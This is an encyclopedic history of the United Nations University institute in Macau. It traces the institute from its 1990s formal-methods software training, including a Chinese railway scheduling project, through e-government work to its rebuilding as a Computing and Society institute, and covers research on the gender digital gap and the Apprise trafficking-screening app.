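# The United Nations University's Macau institute: from software technology to Computing and Society

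## The software institute that came before, 1992 to 2014

The UNU Institute in Macau is a research and training institute of the United Nations University (UNU). It opened in 1992 as the UNU International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST), where computer scientists from developing countries learned to build reliable software. By 2014, when UNU reconstituted it as the UNU Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS), it was already doing much more than teaching software. The name UNU Macau replaced UNU-CS in everyday use around 2018 and 2019.

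UNU dates from 1973 and has its headquarters in Tokyo. Its *Strategic Plan 2009–2012* defines it as "an international community of scholars" within the UN system, working on human security and development, particularly in developing countries. UNU's Council sets its principles and policies, governs its operations, and approves its work programme and budget every two years (United Nations University, 2016). The UN Secretary-General and the Director-General of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, jointly appoint the Council's members. Those announced in United Nations (2010) were appointed for six years.

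### A school for software professionals

Between 1987 and 1989, UNU conducted two studies on whether to set up an institute for computing in developing countries. For the first, the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner wrote a report on the subjects such an institute could cover. The second, a feasibility study, argued that the institute was needed. The Council then decided to establish it in Macau, and Bjørner became its first director.

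Bjørner described the plan in a founding paper that the United Nations University published. On 12 March 1991 UNU signed agreements in Macau with the territory's Governor and with the governments of Portugal and China. Portugal administered Macau until December 1999, when it handed the territory over to China. The institute began with an endowment of US$20 million and a pledge to raise it to US$30 million, though most projects and courses would need outside money. The institute opened in July 1992.

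Bjørner argued that computer use in developing countries was growing fast, but that they lacked both the professionals to staff a software industry and the teachers to train them. Imported software was no substitute, in his view, because countries needed programs in their own languages and suited to their own conditions. He thought the gap could close because software technology was still "in its infancy". The institute would transfer knowledge and prototypes, and leave equipment mainly to the development banks and other UN agencies.

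On paper the audience was very wide. It ran from local officials and small businesses in the least developed countries, who would take short courses in using software, to research scientists. What the institute became known for sat at the upper end of that range. In the institute's thirtieth-anniversary book, by Sofia Jesus (2023), Bjørner recalls a training programme in two stages:

1. Institute staff lectured for two weeks at a university in a developing country, first in China, then in Vietnam, India, the Philippines and elsewhere. They gave answering questions priority over getting through all the material.
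2. The lecturers nominated two to four of the participants as fellows, who came to Macau for 12 to 18 months and sometimes longer.

In Macau each staff member typically mentored three fellows. Some fellows built software for their own countries and others worked on the underlying theory, and weekly seminars brought the two groups together. Jonathan Bowen (1999), a British computer scientist who visited the institute for a summer, describes it in *Beijing takes the software pearl in Macau's crown*. Fellows took a few intensive courses at the start of the year and then chose a topic with a tutor, often as part of a postgraduate degree at home. Some countries had no undergraduate degree in computer science, and the institute could help them write their first curriculum.

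Bjørner says that the fellows were as good as the best candidates from Western universities by the time they left, and that many now lead the institutions they went back to. His assessment warrants some caution because he founded the institute and was writing in a commemorative book.

### Formal methods and the Chinese railway

The institute specialised in formal methods, which are techniques for describing software mathematically and proving that its behaviour meets a specification. Such a proof covers every situation that the mathematical description allows, while testing checks only some of the situations a program might meet.

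A small illustration (invented here, and much simpler than any real railway) shows how this works. Divide a line into sections and assume that each train stands on exactly one section at a time. Write pos(t) for the section where train t stands. The safety rule "no two trains on one track section" then becomes a property:

For any two different trains a and b, pos(a) ≠ pos(b).

Suppose the software can change the situation only through an operation move(t, s), which puts train t on section s and may run only when section s is empty.

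- At the start the trains stand on different sections, so the property holds.
- Now assume that it holds before some move. Any two trains that stayed put are still on different sections. The train that moved is on s, and s was empty, so it shares its section with nobody. The property therefore holds after the move as well.

Therefore, no sequence of moves can bring two trains onto one section. If a programmer forgets the condition, the proof fails at the sentence about the moving train, which is where the bug is. The guarantee covers only what is in the description, which leaves out drivers who run past a red signal and trains long enough to straddle two sections.

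The institute's best-known use of these methods was a project with China's Ministry of Railways. Bjørner (2025), in *Railways*, dates its start to 1992 and recalls four or five fellows working under Søren Prehn and later Chris George. The team aimed to help dispatchers, who decide which train goes when. According to George's *A Theory of Distributing Train Rescheduling*, the team began the first phase by writing a formal model of the railway network and its timetable in the specification language of RAISE, a set of formal methods and tools. Working by hand, they then developed the model into a prototype that displayed the timetable and let a dispatcher edit it.

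George's example involves two trains on a route where overtaking is possible only at stations. In the timetable, the fast train Y1 overtakes the slower K542 at a station he spells Danyan. If Y1 leaves Nanjing ten minutes late, both trains are due to leave Danyan at the same moment. The tool reports the conflict, and the dispatcher can then either hold K542 until Y1 has gone through or delay Y1 a little more and let it overtake at the next station, Changzhou.

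So the real tool, unlike the illustration, let a timetable break the safety rules and alerted the dispatcher when it did. George had practical reasons for this. Dispatchers have to record what actually happened, including a train that arrives after it was due to leave, and in a hurry they may need to settle the next few minutes and sort out the rest later. Rules such as "no two trains on the same station track at overlapping times" therefore became checks on the timetable, and a timetable that passed them all counted as feasible.

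The proofs in George's paper concern what happens when several offices share the work. In China each dispatch unit looked after its own group of stations, over communications that could be slow and unreliable. If every unit checked only its own part of the timetable, would the units together find the same problems as one check of the whole? George turned the question into an equation, where check(x) is the set of warnings that a check produces for timetable x:

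check(whole timetable) = check(part 1) ∪ check(part 2) ∪ …

When the equation holds, splitting up the work loses no warnings and adds no false ones. It holds for a check that trains use only tracks and lines that connect at a station, because that station's own records contain everything needed. It doesn't hold for a check that every train has a next stop until its last, because the missing stop may belong to a neighbouring unit, in which case neither unit can raise the warning alone. George applied the same analysis to timetable changes. Recording an arrival affects one station and can stay local, while adding a stop to a journey also alters the previous stop, which may be in another unit's area. The analysis showed in advance when the units had to communicate.

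It is less clear how much of this work the railway put into use. In the anniversary book, the president of the Macao Foundation, a local sponsor, credits the institute with one of China's first computer-based railway scheduling solutions, and Bjørner says that several of the institute's projects led to deployed software. George, writing during the project, reports that a prototype had been installed in the first target area and was still being evaluated, and that the version for several dispatch units was yet to come. His paper is the better evidence for the state of the project in the mid-1990s, and it suggests that the software was given a serious trial.

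### Electronic government, from 2004

The institute kept this focus for its first decade. Its second director, Zhou Chaochen, still described the mission in *UNU and UNU/IIST* (2003) as strengthening developing countries' capabilities in software technology. A year later the institute took on a different kind of work, helping the government of Macau digitize its services and internal work.

Tomasz Janowski, who led the project, had spent seven years at the institute as a formal methods researcher. He told Jesus that digital government was new to him and radically new to the institute. He arrived in February 2004, and within a week or two the government had rejected the first concept for the project, called eMacao. He recalls that a focus on technical questions was too narrow and that the team had to start from what the agencies needed instead of "pursuing our own interests".

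The team then spent six weeks interviewing managers and technical staff daily in 44 government agencies. They cross-checked the answers and in 2005 presented the findings to a conference of all agency directors. *Planning for e-government* (Estevez, Janowski and Ojo, 2005) describes a survey method developed from this approach and built around the services that agencies provide.

The eMacao project ended in 2006, and a programme of the same name carried out 22 further projects up to 2014. *從集中式到分散式集群架構* (張, 2017), an independent article on Macau's electronic government, describes a two-year project and a three-year second phase, with more than ten projects in all. The two counts probably cover different periods, since those five years end well before 2014.

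Few of the 22 projects sound like software engineering. Janowski lists strategic technology planning, knowledge management, technology leadership and matching technology to an agency's business. *Coordination Offices for e-Government*, by Estevez, Janowski and colleagues, starts from the premise that governments gain from electronic services only if they also reorganise the work within and between their agencies, which is an institutional question that proofs about programs cannot answer.

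In 2007 the institute held the first International Conference on Theory and Practice of Electronic Governance (ICEGOV) in Macau, with the Center for Technology in Government at the University at Albany in New York and a UN training centre in South Korea. It drew 180 participants, 148 of them from outside Macau, and 159 submissions from authors in 54 countries and regions. Its local sponsors included the Macau Foundation, the tourist office and the post office, according to ICEGOV. Janowski says that, unlike other conferences in the field, it put development at the centre of digital government. Later editions were held in Cairo, Bogotá, Beijing and other cities.

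Janowski roughly estimates that eMacao and related projects trained well over 1,000 people, from Macau's technical staff to cabinet ministers in Kyrgyzstan and the Maldives. In Colombia, the team helped establish the post of government chief information officer in law and in the structure of the state. The institute's fellows in the 1990s had been programmers and lecturers, but many of these later trainees ran ministries or their technology departments. The staff who taught them had come from other fields and learned the subject on the job. Software research continued, but a large part of the institute had spent ten years studying how governments work. In 2014, Janowski's team moved to Guimarães, Portugal, where UNU made electronic governance a separate unit.

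### The plan of 2010

The institute changed its stated mission before it changed its name. In June 2010 UNU announced Peter Haddawy as director (*UNU Centre Media Releases*, 2010). That same year the institute drew up a five-year plan to apply information and communication technologies (ICT) to problems of sustainable development. *UNU Reviews Research on ICT for Sustainable Development* (2011), a news item from the think tank IISD, lists the plan's four themes as education, governance, health and poverty.

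The University at Albany's *Sharon Dawes Named Advisory Board Chair for United Nations University Institute* (2011) gives the clearest explanation of the change. The institute had existed to train computer scientists who would go home and teach the next generation. By 2011, according to the announcement, ordinary universities in places like India and Singapore were doing that job, so the institute under Haddawy had turned to developing and applying ICT for sustainable development. This reasoning comes from the institute's own partners, but it is plausible. It implies that Bjørner's original argument had weakened, because the shortage of teachers was easing, at least in the larger Asian countries. The new mission also suited the parent body, whose plan for 2009 to 2012 was subtitled "Towards Sustainable Solutions for Global Problems".

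The institute was moving into ICT for development, the study and design of ICT meant to improve social, economic or political conditions in poorer countries and communities. *How ICT can make a difference*, a 2010 report by IICD, an organisation working in Africa and Latin America, gives examples such as farmers who get market prices by mobile phone and rural doctors who consult specialists over the internet. The 2010 plan came five years before the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states adopted in September 2015. The SDGs later became the standard frame for such work at the UN.

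The institute carried out part of the plan. IISD expected a doctoral programme in ICT and sustainable development to start in January 2012, and UNU-IIST's *Double PhD in ICT for Sustainable Development* advertised scholarships for students starting that September. The anniversary book's list of projects for the early 2010s includes electronic governance for sustainable development and a secure design for electronic health records. The same list shows that the institute was already working on open-source software for environmental and health uses in the years before Haddawy arrived.

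The institute had made sustainable development its official mission in 2010, so that was not new in 2014. Both accounts from 2011 describe an institute that would apply technology to problems in health, schooling or government. Neither mentions research into how computing affects society, the subject reflected in the institute's 2014 name.

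## How the institute was rebuilt under Michael Best

UNU renamed the Macau institute in 2014, but building up its research staff took years. When Michael L. Best, an American professor of computing and international affairs, became director on 17 January 2015, the whole staff was "just me and one finance person", as he recalled in UNU's *End of an Era*, a farewell interview from late 2018.

### The decision of 2014

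According to Jesus, Janowski's electronic-government team left in 2014 and the institute "then went into restructuring". UNU put Janowski in charge of the new unit in Guimarães, the Operating Unit on Policy-Driven Electronic Governance (UNU-EGOV), and his longtime colleague Elsa Estevez joined him. The unit grew out of a Centre for Electronic Governance that the Macau institute had set up in 2007, and it was still running the ICEGOV conference in 2023. It is formally an operating unit rather than an institute, and the UN Board of Auditors lists it under the UNU Centre, the university's central administration, in the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2018).

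In *Prof. Michael Best Appointed Director of UNU Institute on Computing and Society*, a press release dated 21 January 2015, United Nations University (UNU) said that it had established UNU-CS in 2014 and that the new institute "supersedes" UNU-IIST. The UNU Council establishes institutes, so it presumably made the decision, but UNU cited no resolution and gave no exact date.

UNU didn't give a reason either, and neither Janowski nor Best offers one in his interviews. The institute had already changed its mission in 2010 because universities in parts of Asia now trained computer scientists themselves, so this doesn't explain why UNU went much further four years later. UNU may have rebuilt the institute because Janowski's team had left, or it may have moved the team because it already planned to rebuild. Jesus gives the order of these events but doesn't say whether one caused the other.

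UNU was also reorganising elsewhere. In 2011 it had an Institute of Advanced Studies in Yokohama and an Institute for Sustainability and Peace in Tokyo. By 2017 the auditors listed neither, but listed an Institute for the Advanced Study of Sustainability in Tokyo, founded in 2014. In the strategic plan it adopted in 2014, UNU acknowledged that several institutes were in financial difficulty, and it wanted to be able to close those with poor research or too little funding. The changes at Macau may have been part of this overhaul, though the auditors don't connect the two.

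If the Macau institute was among those in financial difficulty, there was little sign of it in 2010 and 2011. The auditors set out its accounts for those two years in the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2012):

| UNU-IIST, 2010–2011 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Income from the endowment | 4.00 |
| Government of Macau | 1.35 |
| Other income | 0.55 |
| **Total income** | **5.90** |
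| Staff | 3.00 |
| Research, training and dissemination | 1.57 |
| Offices, travel, equipment and services | 1.27 |
| **Total spending** | **5.84** |

The endowment stood at $36.5 million at the end of 2011. Donors had paid in about $30 million of that, which matches the sum Bjørner said the founders had pledged. Among UNU's institutes, only the one for development economics in Helsinki had a larger endowment. Macau drew about $2 million a year from its fund without having to win grants, which probably made it easier for UNU to start again with almost no staff.

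The auditors made no specific criticism of the institute in 2012, but this is weak evidence that all was well. They hadn't visited it, and they complained that UNU as a whole had no regular way of monitoring its projects.

UNU seems to have replaced the institute without any recent outside assessment of its work, so a bad review probably didn't prompt the change either. UNU's policy is to have outside experts evaluate each institute every four to five years, but United Nations auditors found that the last evaluation in Macau dated from 1997. By 2014 that evaluation was 17 years old, and it predated the electronic-government programme.

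It is unclear what happened to the formal-methods researchers. The institute spent $3 million on staff in 2010 and 2011, but according to Best, none of its researchers were left by January 2015. Janowski discusses his own team's move but not his former colleagues in software research. The timeline in the anniversary book lists no research projects between 2012 and 2017 and omits the founding of UNU-CS.

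### 2014, 2015 or 2016

Sources date the new institute to different years because it took shape over three years. UNU dates it to 2014, the year of the decision. The auditors give 2015 as the founding year. They also date UNU-EGOV to 2015, a year later than Jesus does, so they probably counted from when each unit started work.

Best spent his first months as director in Atlanta, where he kept teaching through the spring semester. He planned to move to Macau afterwards, according to Georgia Tech's *Best to Spearhead United Nations University Institute* (2015). On 26 June 2015 the Macau newspaper *Ponto Final* ran an article in Portuguese whose headline announced a "novo projecto e novo director" (a new project and a new director), as cited in the encyclopedia entry *United Nations University Institute in Macau*.

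The decision is best dated to 2014, and the start of work under the new name to 2015. In March 2016 Tim Unwin, a specialist in ICT for development, still called the institute a "re-start-up", and anyone who first came across it around then could easily have thought it began that year.

### The mandate of January 2015

UNU wanted the new institute to work on the problems that developing societies face in computing and information technology, through policy-relevant research and doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships. According to the UNU press release, the goal was to "nurture the next generation of computer and social scientists", who would help shape the global information society as well as benefit from it.

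Like the old institute, the rebuilt one offered fellowships and was interested in applying technology, but it now also trained social scientists alongside computer scientists. Computer scientists can establish whether a program works and how to run it in a rural clinic. An institute also needs people who study societies to find out who gains from the program and who loses.

UNU named no specific topics, and Best took the mandate to be very broad. Around the time of his appointment, he told Georgia Tech's student newspaper, The Technique, that the mandate covered anything to do with computing and communication technologies in the developing world, which was "quite a large space" (*Best shares thoughts on new UN position*). He planned to spend his first few months deciding what to focus on.

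The SDGs played no part in this mandate, because they were adopted in September 2015, eight months after the press release. Best didn't mention them in his farewell interview either, although the questions were mostly about his own experience. By 2023 they were central to how the institute described itself. Jingbo Huang, the director by then, told Jesus that the SDGs were "a representation and implementation of the UN Charter" and presented the institute's work on digital technology in that light.

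### A director from ICT for development

The mandate left so much open that the choice of director mattered a great deal. Best had a first degree in computer science and engineering from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had headed the eDevelopment group at the MIT Media Lab and directed Media Lab Asia in India. At Georgia Tech he held a joint post in international affairs and computing and ran a laboratory on technology and international development. He had also co-founded the journal *Information Technologies and International Development*.

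According to his Georgia Tech biography, Best studied how to design mobile and internet services in low-income countries of Africa and Asia, what effect they have, and how to measure whether they help development. He was also interested in ICT in countries recovering from conflict, including its role in reconstruction and reconciliation. One of his projects used social media to monitor national elections in African countries so that people could respond to fraud, intimidation or violence during the vote.

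This work has to be evaluated differently from the old institute's. The railway team could check a timetable against a formal specification, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a fair election. A monitoring system might collect every message correctly and still fail because voters don't trust it or officials ignore what it finds, so researchers have to study the voters and officials as well as the software. Best's career combined these two kinds of expertise, which UNU now wanted to teach together.

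Best expected to bring some of his research with him. He told The Technique that part of the institute's work would concern civic engagement and political development, and that he would probably continue his work on peacebuilding. But he expected to have less time for research than he had as a professor.

### Hiring a staff and setting priorities

Best called the institute a start-up and compared his job to a chief executive's. He had to set its direction, plan the hiring and manage it day to day. Some mornings he woke up thinking the job was the most amazing thing he had ever had the chance to do, and on others it seemed "insane, impossible". He hoped to bring students from Georgia Tech for a week, a summer or a term.

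Best said that by late 2018 the institute had a core group of researchers, a small administrative team, a programme for visitors and a large network of outside partners. He gave no staff numbers. He admitted to "some bumps along the way" but didn't describe them.

Best thought of the institute as part research laboratory and part UN policy think tank. He aimed to put about two thirds of its energy into research and one third into policy, and he believed it had broadly reached that balance. He told United Nations University that some other UNU units balanced the two differently. He didn't explain how he measured "energy", so the figures are better evidence of his priorities than of how staff spent their time.

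The institute also had an advisory board, which Sharon Dawes of the University at Albany had chaired from 2011. Under the strategic plan for 2015 to 2019, UNU gave the boards of all its institutes a stronger role in oversight. The boards were to make sure that research projects were ambitious enough and that the institutes set fundraising targets. Best doesn't mention the board in either interview, so its influence on his choices in Macau is hard to judge.

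### Money and oversight up to 2018

UNU gets nothing from the regular UN budget, as the auditors explain in the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2019). It depends on voluntary contributions and income from its endowment fund. Contributions to UNU's institutes as a whole fell sharply in Best's time, from $43.3 million in 2014, slightly more than the institutes spent, to $25.4 million in 2017, a third of their spending. Investment income helped in 2016 and 2017, though the auditors thought it too volatile to rely on in the long run.

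In December 2017 the UNU Council discussed closing one of the institutes. The auditors don't name the institute or indicate that it was the one in Macau.

These figures are for all the institutes together. If Macau's funding still looked roughly as it had in 2010 and 2011, its endowment protected it from donors who failed to pay but left it more exposed than most institutes to the financial markets. In 2018, for example, UNU recorded a deficit of $32.1 million, mainly because its endowment fund had lost value. Macau's share of the fund, $36.5 million in 2011, was also slightly below the $40 million to $60 million that UNU set in 2016 as a guideline for the endowment of any new institute.

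UNU planned the Macau institute's overdue evaluation for 2018, 21 years after the last one. It told the auditors that evaluations might not keep to a regular schedule when an institute's director changed unexpectedly.

### Best's departure

Best left the institute in late 2018. Georgia Tech had given him leave for a four-year post, and he went back when the leave ended.

Best said he wished he had launched a series of public talks he had planned. He expected the series to start in early 2019. Since his arrival, he had also worked towards renovating the institute's laboratory space, and the work was about to begin with support from the Macau Foundation. The foundation also had a formal role in the institute. In Jesus's book, its president describes it as the body that carries out the protocol on the institute's operations in Macau.

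The building was Casa Silva Mendes, the institute's home since 1999. The staff moved out for the renovation on 5 November 2018, and the City University of Macau lent them offices, according to UNU Macau's *Temporary Relocation* (2018). The two institutions also agreed to work together on data science. When Best left, the research group was working from the borrowed offices, and UNU made interim arrangements while it searched internationally for a new director.

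## What the new research programme studied and found

In 2015, when Best still had almost no staff, the institute advertised research fellowships in three laboratories:

- The Digital Peace Lab would study technology for peacebuilding, human security and responding to crises, including ways to limit displacement.
- The Gender Tech Lab would work on technology that gives women more power and helps communities lead their own development.
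- The Small Data Lab would turn local data into knowledge that citizens could trust and act on, and use it to improve global datasets.

The timeline in Jesus's anniversary book lists three projects for 2017. Two, on the digital gender gap and on technology for peacekeeping, match laboratories planned in 2015. The third, "Migrant Tech", was new. The migration research produced Apprise, a phone app for screening possible victims of human trafficking. Most of the publications came out after Best left in late 2018, although much of the work was done while he was director.

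Little is on record about the peacekeeping research, and it is unclear whether the Digital Peace Lab found anything that peacekeepers could use. The timeline gives the title "Improving Peacekeeping through Tech" but no publication or result. Huang told Jesus that drones help protect UN peacekeepers by improving their reconnaissance, but she offered this as a general example and didn't attribute it to the institute's research. In March 2019, after Best's directorship had ended, the institute still had a senior research assistant, Dhaval Modi, who worked on peacebuilding and technology.

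### A review of the evidence on women and technology

The gender research was part of EQUALS, a partnership that aims to close the digital gap between women and men by 2030. Five organisations founded it in 2016: UNU, UN Women, the International Trade Centre, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) and GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. UNU led the partnership's research group through the Macau institute.

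*Taking Stock* (Sey and Hafkin, 2019), the group's first report, was published in March 2019. Araba Sey was a principal research fellow at the institute, and Nancy Hafkin is a specialist in gender and information technology. Fifty-three researchers from more than 20 organisations contributed, and the German development ministry paid for the work. The group had finished its first phase of research in 2018, according to Our World's *Advancing Research for Gender Equality in the Digital Age*, so the report mainly reflects work done under Best.

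The institute's researchers asked how equal women and men are in access to ICT, digital skills and leadership of the technology industry, and how good the data on these topics are. They reviewed official statistics, academic research and reports by companies and agencies, mostly as they stood in June 2018, but did not run a global survey. Outside authors wrote a further 12 chapters, some with original data. One chapter, on the Global South, draws on nationally representative surveys in 17 countries, according to LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess chapter in UNU-Equals report on gender digital equality* (2019).

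These are some of the main figures:

| Subject | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use | About 250 million fewer women than men online in 2017 | ITU estimate, worldwide |
| Mobile internet | Women 26% less likely than men to use it | GSMA estimate, low- and middle-income countries |
| Programming | 3.5% of women and 7.8% of men can write a program | Self-reports, 49 countries |
| ICT and related professions | Women hold under 35% of jobs on average | Range from 2% to 60% by country and sector |
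| Government | A woman was ICT minister in 28 countries | Worldwide count |

The percentages need some care, because the agencies measure gaps in different ways. Sey and Hafkin normally use the absolute gap, and GSMA uses the relative one:

absolute gap = women's rate − men's rate

relative gap = (women's rate − men's rate) ÷ men's rate

If 50% of men and 37% of women in a country use mobile internet, the absolute gap is 13 percentage points and the relative gap is 26%. The relative gap is also 26% if the rates are 10% and 7.4%, but the absolute gap is then only 2.6 points. So GSMA's relative figure can't be compared with an absolute one, such as the 17-point gap in computer use that the ITU recorded in one Asian country.

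Germany and Austria were among the ten countries where women lagged furthest behind men in internet use, and Japan and South Korea were among the ten where they lagged furthest in computer use. In several countries in Latin America and the Middle East, more women than men used computers. Don Rodney Junio of the institute, who wrote the chapter on access, concludes that the gap persists whatever a country's income or general level of access, and that it widens as technologies become more sophisticated and expensive.

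The pattern is similar for skills. In Europe there was no gender gap in basic digital skills, but 31% of men and 27% of women reported skills above the basic level. The gender gap in programming was close to zero in Brunei and Zimbabwe but more than ten percentage points in Luxembourg and most of Scandinavia.

Most of these skills figures are self-reported, and Sey and Hafkin warn that men tend to overrate their digital skills while women underrate theirs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead had people solve problems on a computer. It found a moderate male lead at the highest level, about five points in Japan and less in most other countries. The OECD tested different skills, so its results don't show that the self-reported gaps are exaggerated, but they are a reason to treat self-reports with caution.

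The institute also collected its own data on women in leadership. Best, by then back at Georgia Tech, and Modi found that women made up 18% of the top executives at 95 promising artificial intelligence companies, and that one company in five had no women in these posts. At 18 leading American university programmes in the field, women made up 22% of the academic staff on average. These samples are small and mostly from rich countries, but they provide data missing from official statistics.

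There are many such holes. Sey and Hafkin devote a whole chapter to missing data, and it may be the most useful part of the report:

- Figures for computer use by sex came from 34 countries in Europe and six in Africa.
- Of the 49 countries with data on programming, three were in Africa, two in Latin America and none in Oceania.
- Only nine countries had figures for every digital skill that the ITU monitors.
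- Figures on women who own businesses covered business in general, with nothing specific to ICT.
- No agency tracked women's part in the bodies that regulate ICT, and nobody systematically collected data on online violence against women.

The regions with the least data include Africa, where the ITU found that the gender gap in internet use widened between 2013 and 2017 while it narrowed elsewhere. An average over reporting countries therefore reflects Europe most. One contribution describes how researchers estimated the gap in internet access where no official figures existed, using the counts of female and male users in each country that Facebook gives advertisers. The method extends coverage most in poorer countries, but it depends on how closely Facebook's users resemble other internet users.

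Sey and Hafkin group the barriers women face under infrastructure, cost, ability, interest, safety and social context, and report that studies of them sometimes contradict each other, even within one country. They find no single strategy that reliably closes the gender gap. Their caution is fair, because a review of this kind can show where women are behind but usually can't isolate the cause.

### Apprise, an interview on a phone

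The migration researchers, led by Hannah Thinyane, collected their own evidence. They worked mainly in Thailand, where reports of abuse in the fishing industry had drawn attention to how badly inspectors were identifying victims. They partnered with the Mekong Club, an anti-slavery organisation, and their funders included two foundations, Humanity United and the Freedom Fund.

The fullest account is by Thinyane, Sassetti and colleagues (2020), in *Use of New Technologies for Consistent and Proactive Screening of Vulnerable Populations*. They start by noting that the authorities knew of about 85,600 trafficking victims worldwide in 2018, roughly 0.3% of the estimated 24.9 million. The people who might find the rest, whom they call frontline responders, include charity workers, labour inspectors, police and the auditors who check factories for big brands.

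The first consultation, in April 2017, consisted of six focus groups with 34 people in four Thai towns and cities. Participants included survivors of trafficking, charities, investigators and international organisations. Thinyane asked how responders identified victims, how they and migrant workers already used technology, and how it might help them. The team had held five consultations with more than 170 people by the time Thinyane and Bhat presented their paper *Apprise* at a computing conference in Glasgow in 2019. By September 2019 the total had reached 1,540 participants. Of these, 598 were charity workers and 201, or about one in eight, were vulnerable workers, the group the app was meant to protect.

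Responders described four obstacles to a first interview with a worker:

- **Language.** Inspectors didn't know in advance which languages they would need and couldn't bring translators for all of them. At one dock, an inspector asked a boat's own cook to translate for the crew.
- **Training.** Exploiters change their methods. Some responders still looked only for signs of violence after employers had moved on to withholding wages and identity papers.
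- **Trust.** Workers feared the responders, while some responders thought that workers were wasting their time or "just want to get off a boat". Participants also spoke of exploiters who bribed translators.
- **Privacy.** Interviews took place among colleagues and bosses, so workers played down their situation or gave answers they seemed to have rehearsed.

Some responders wanted surveillance cameras, and others wanted a machine that could translate any language. The researchers thought such a machine was technically infeasible at the time, but the request led them to a simpler idea. If the questions are fixed in advance, people can translate and record them once, and a phone can play them in the worker's language.

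The team built Apprise around this idea. It is an expert system, which means that it draws conclusions from answers by applying rules. An interview goes as follows:

1. The responder chooses a list of questions and hands the worker the phone and a pair of headphones.
2. The worker taps a flag, hears the name of the language spoken in that language, and confirms the choice.
3. A video explains the purpose of the interview and how to use the app, and asks for consent.
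4. The worker hears each question and answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", or skips it. The last question is whether the worker wants help to leave the job.
5. The app calculates how vulnerable the worker's situation is, tells the worker, and asks again about staying or leaving.
6. The worker returns the phone. The responder sees an overall rating, a rating for each type of problem, the worker's age and whether the worker wants help.

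The app stores the answers on the phone until it has a connection, then uploads them and deletes the local copy.

Several details protect the worker from anyone watching. The screen doesn't show which question is playing, and the app picks at random between different wordings so that nobody can memorise the order. The results screen shows the responder categories such as withheld wages or physical and sexual violence, but never the individual answers. An early version showed so little that responders couldn't tell what to investigate.

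Charities have used the app in the field since March 2018, according to GISWatch, a civil-society publication on the information society. In April 2018, *Can a new app more safely identify human trafficking victims?* (Rogers, 2018) reported that groups in northern, central and southern Thailand were testing it. Best was director at the time. Global companies also used the app when auditing their suppliers across Asia.

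*Negotiating Trade-Offs* (Thinyane and Gallo, 2021) describes the later government pilot. In mid-2019, the Thai Ministry of Labour and the Royal Thai Navy supported interviews with fishers at four Port-In Port-Out centres in eastern Thailand, where officials inspect fishing vessels. The researchers planned observations before the app's introduction, midway through the pilot and at its end, to study how inspectors used the app to assess working conditions and screen fishers.

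There is good evidence that people used Apprise and that it sometimes revealed information a responder would have missed. At two Thai factories in March 2018, several women answered "yes" to a question about pregnancy testing. At one of these factories, a worker then confirmed to an auditor in person that she had had to take a test before starting her job. The auditor told the managers to make clear that they would no longer test women for pregnancy. At another factory, an auditor asked a woman about her conditions for the first time in her 20 years of factory work. Charities that support sex workers requested French, Kiswahili, Russian and Uzbek, languages for which they had no translators.

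Fishermen told the researchers that they wouldn't answer any questions if a stranger handed them the app, but would be much more willing if it came from a charity worker or an officer they had known for some time. The app can remove the need for a translator, but it still depends on workers trusting the person who hands them the phone. This matters especially at an inspection centre, where that person is an official.

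There is little evidence on whether Apprise led to the identification of more victims. Thinyane and colleagues give no count of victims found through the app and no comparison with ordinary interviews, and their assessment at the fishing centres was still unfinished when they wrote. They say that recorded questions ensure reliable interviews, but they do not report reliability scores or how often the rating missed an exploited worker or raised a false alarm.

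A high rating also doesn't mean that someone is a trafficking victim. The team limited the app to initial screening because the next stage depends on legal definitions and an investigation by the authorities. To show that the app has an effect, researchers would need to screen similar groups of workers with and without it, then compare how many in each group investigators confirmed as victims.

UNU Macau nonetheless quoted Thinyane as saying that the app "has proven to tackle the existing issues in victim identification". This goes further than her team's evidence. The case studies make it plausible that Apprise eased the problems of language and privacy, and the research report makes the more modest claim that the app is one piece of a larger system.

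### People missing from the data

Both projects encountered people whom ordinary records leave out. Mamello Thinyane and Debora Christine, also researchers at the institute, treated this omission as a problem in itself and called it data marginalisation. The subject appears in Jesus's timeline in 2021, well after Best had left, in a project on systems for monitoring COVID-19.

An invented example shows the problem. A country has ten districts of equal size and wants 90% of its people to have clean water. In nine districts 95% of people have it, and in the tenth, a poor one, only 45% do. The national figure is

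(9 × 95 + 45) ÷ 10 = 90%

The country has met its target, and more than half the people in the poor district still have no clean water.

Breaking the average down by district would reveal this, but that is only one of the ways in which people can be missing. Thinyane and Christine distinguish five kinds of missing voice: unknown, silent, muted, unheard and ignored. Taken in their ordinary sense, the words could describe different groups within the poor district:

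- Unknown: families in an unregistered settlement, whom no census lists.
- Silent: households that surveyors visit but that choose not to answer.
- Muted: tenants who would complain if they weren't afraid of their landlord.
- Unheard: people who answered the survey and whose answers disappeared into the national average.
- Ignored: people whose situation officials can see in the district figures and do nothing about.

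The distinction is useful because each problem needs a different solution. A better census would help the families in the settlement but not people whom officials already know about and neglect. The fishers who hid the truth when their employers were present were muted in this sense, and Apprise was an attempt to let them speak.

A framework like this helps a statistician decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how many people are missing. The categories can also overlap, since a household may refuse to answer because it is afraid.

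### Reaching policymakers

Best had wanted about a third of the institute's effort to go into policy. The clearest sign of interest in *Taking Stock* came from within the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote the foreword and called for urgent investment in digital equality, and UN News (2019) covered the findings. The research group also planned a session on them at that year's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN meeting on internet policy, according to IGF's *EQUALS Research Open Forum on Gender Digital Equality* (2019).

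This is evidence that the report received attention. A review can give officials a reason to collect better figures, but its contents can't show whether they did. Better evidence would be a national statistics office that began publishing ICT data by sex after March 2019 and cited the report as a reason.

Apprise came closer to government practice because two Thai authorities let inspectors try it. In *Screening Migrant Workers in Thailand with New Technology* (2019), Thinyane hoped that policymakers would also analyse the pooled answers to find patterns of exploitation by industry and place, and use them to guide law enforcement. The pilot shows that the authorities were willing to test the app, but evidence that it changed policy would require a permanent place in inspections or a rule based on the data. In July 2020 her team was still advising governments to work out how to fund and maintain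 such tools.

For data marginalisation, the comparable evidence would be a health ministry using the five categories to find people missing from its COVID-19 figures and then changing how it counted them.

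## The new name and the institute's direction since 2018

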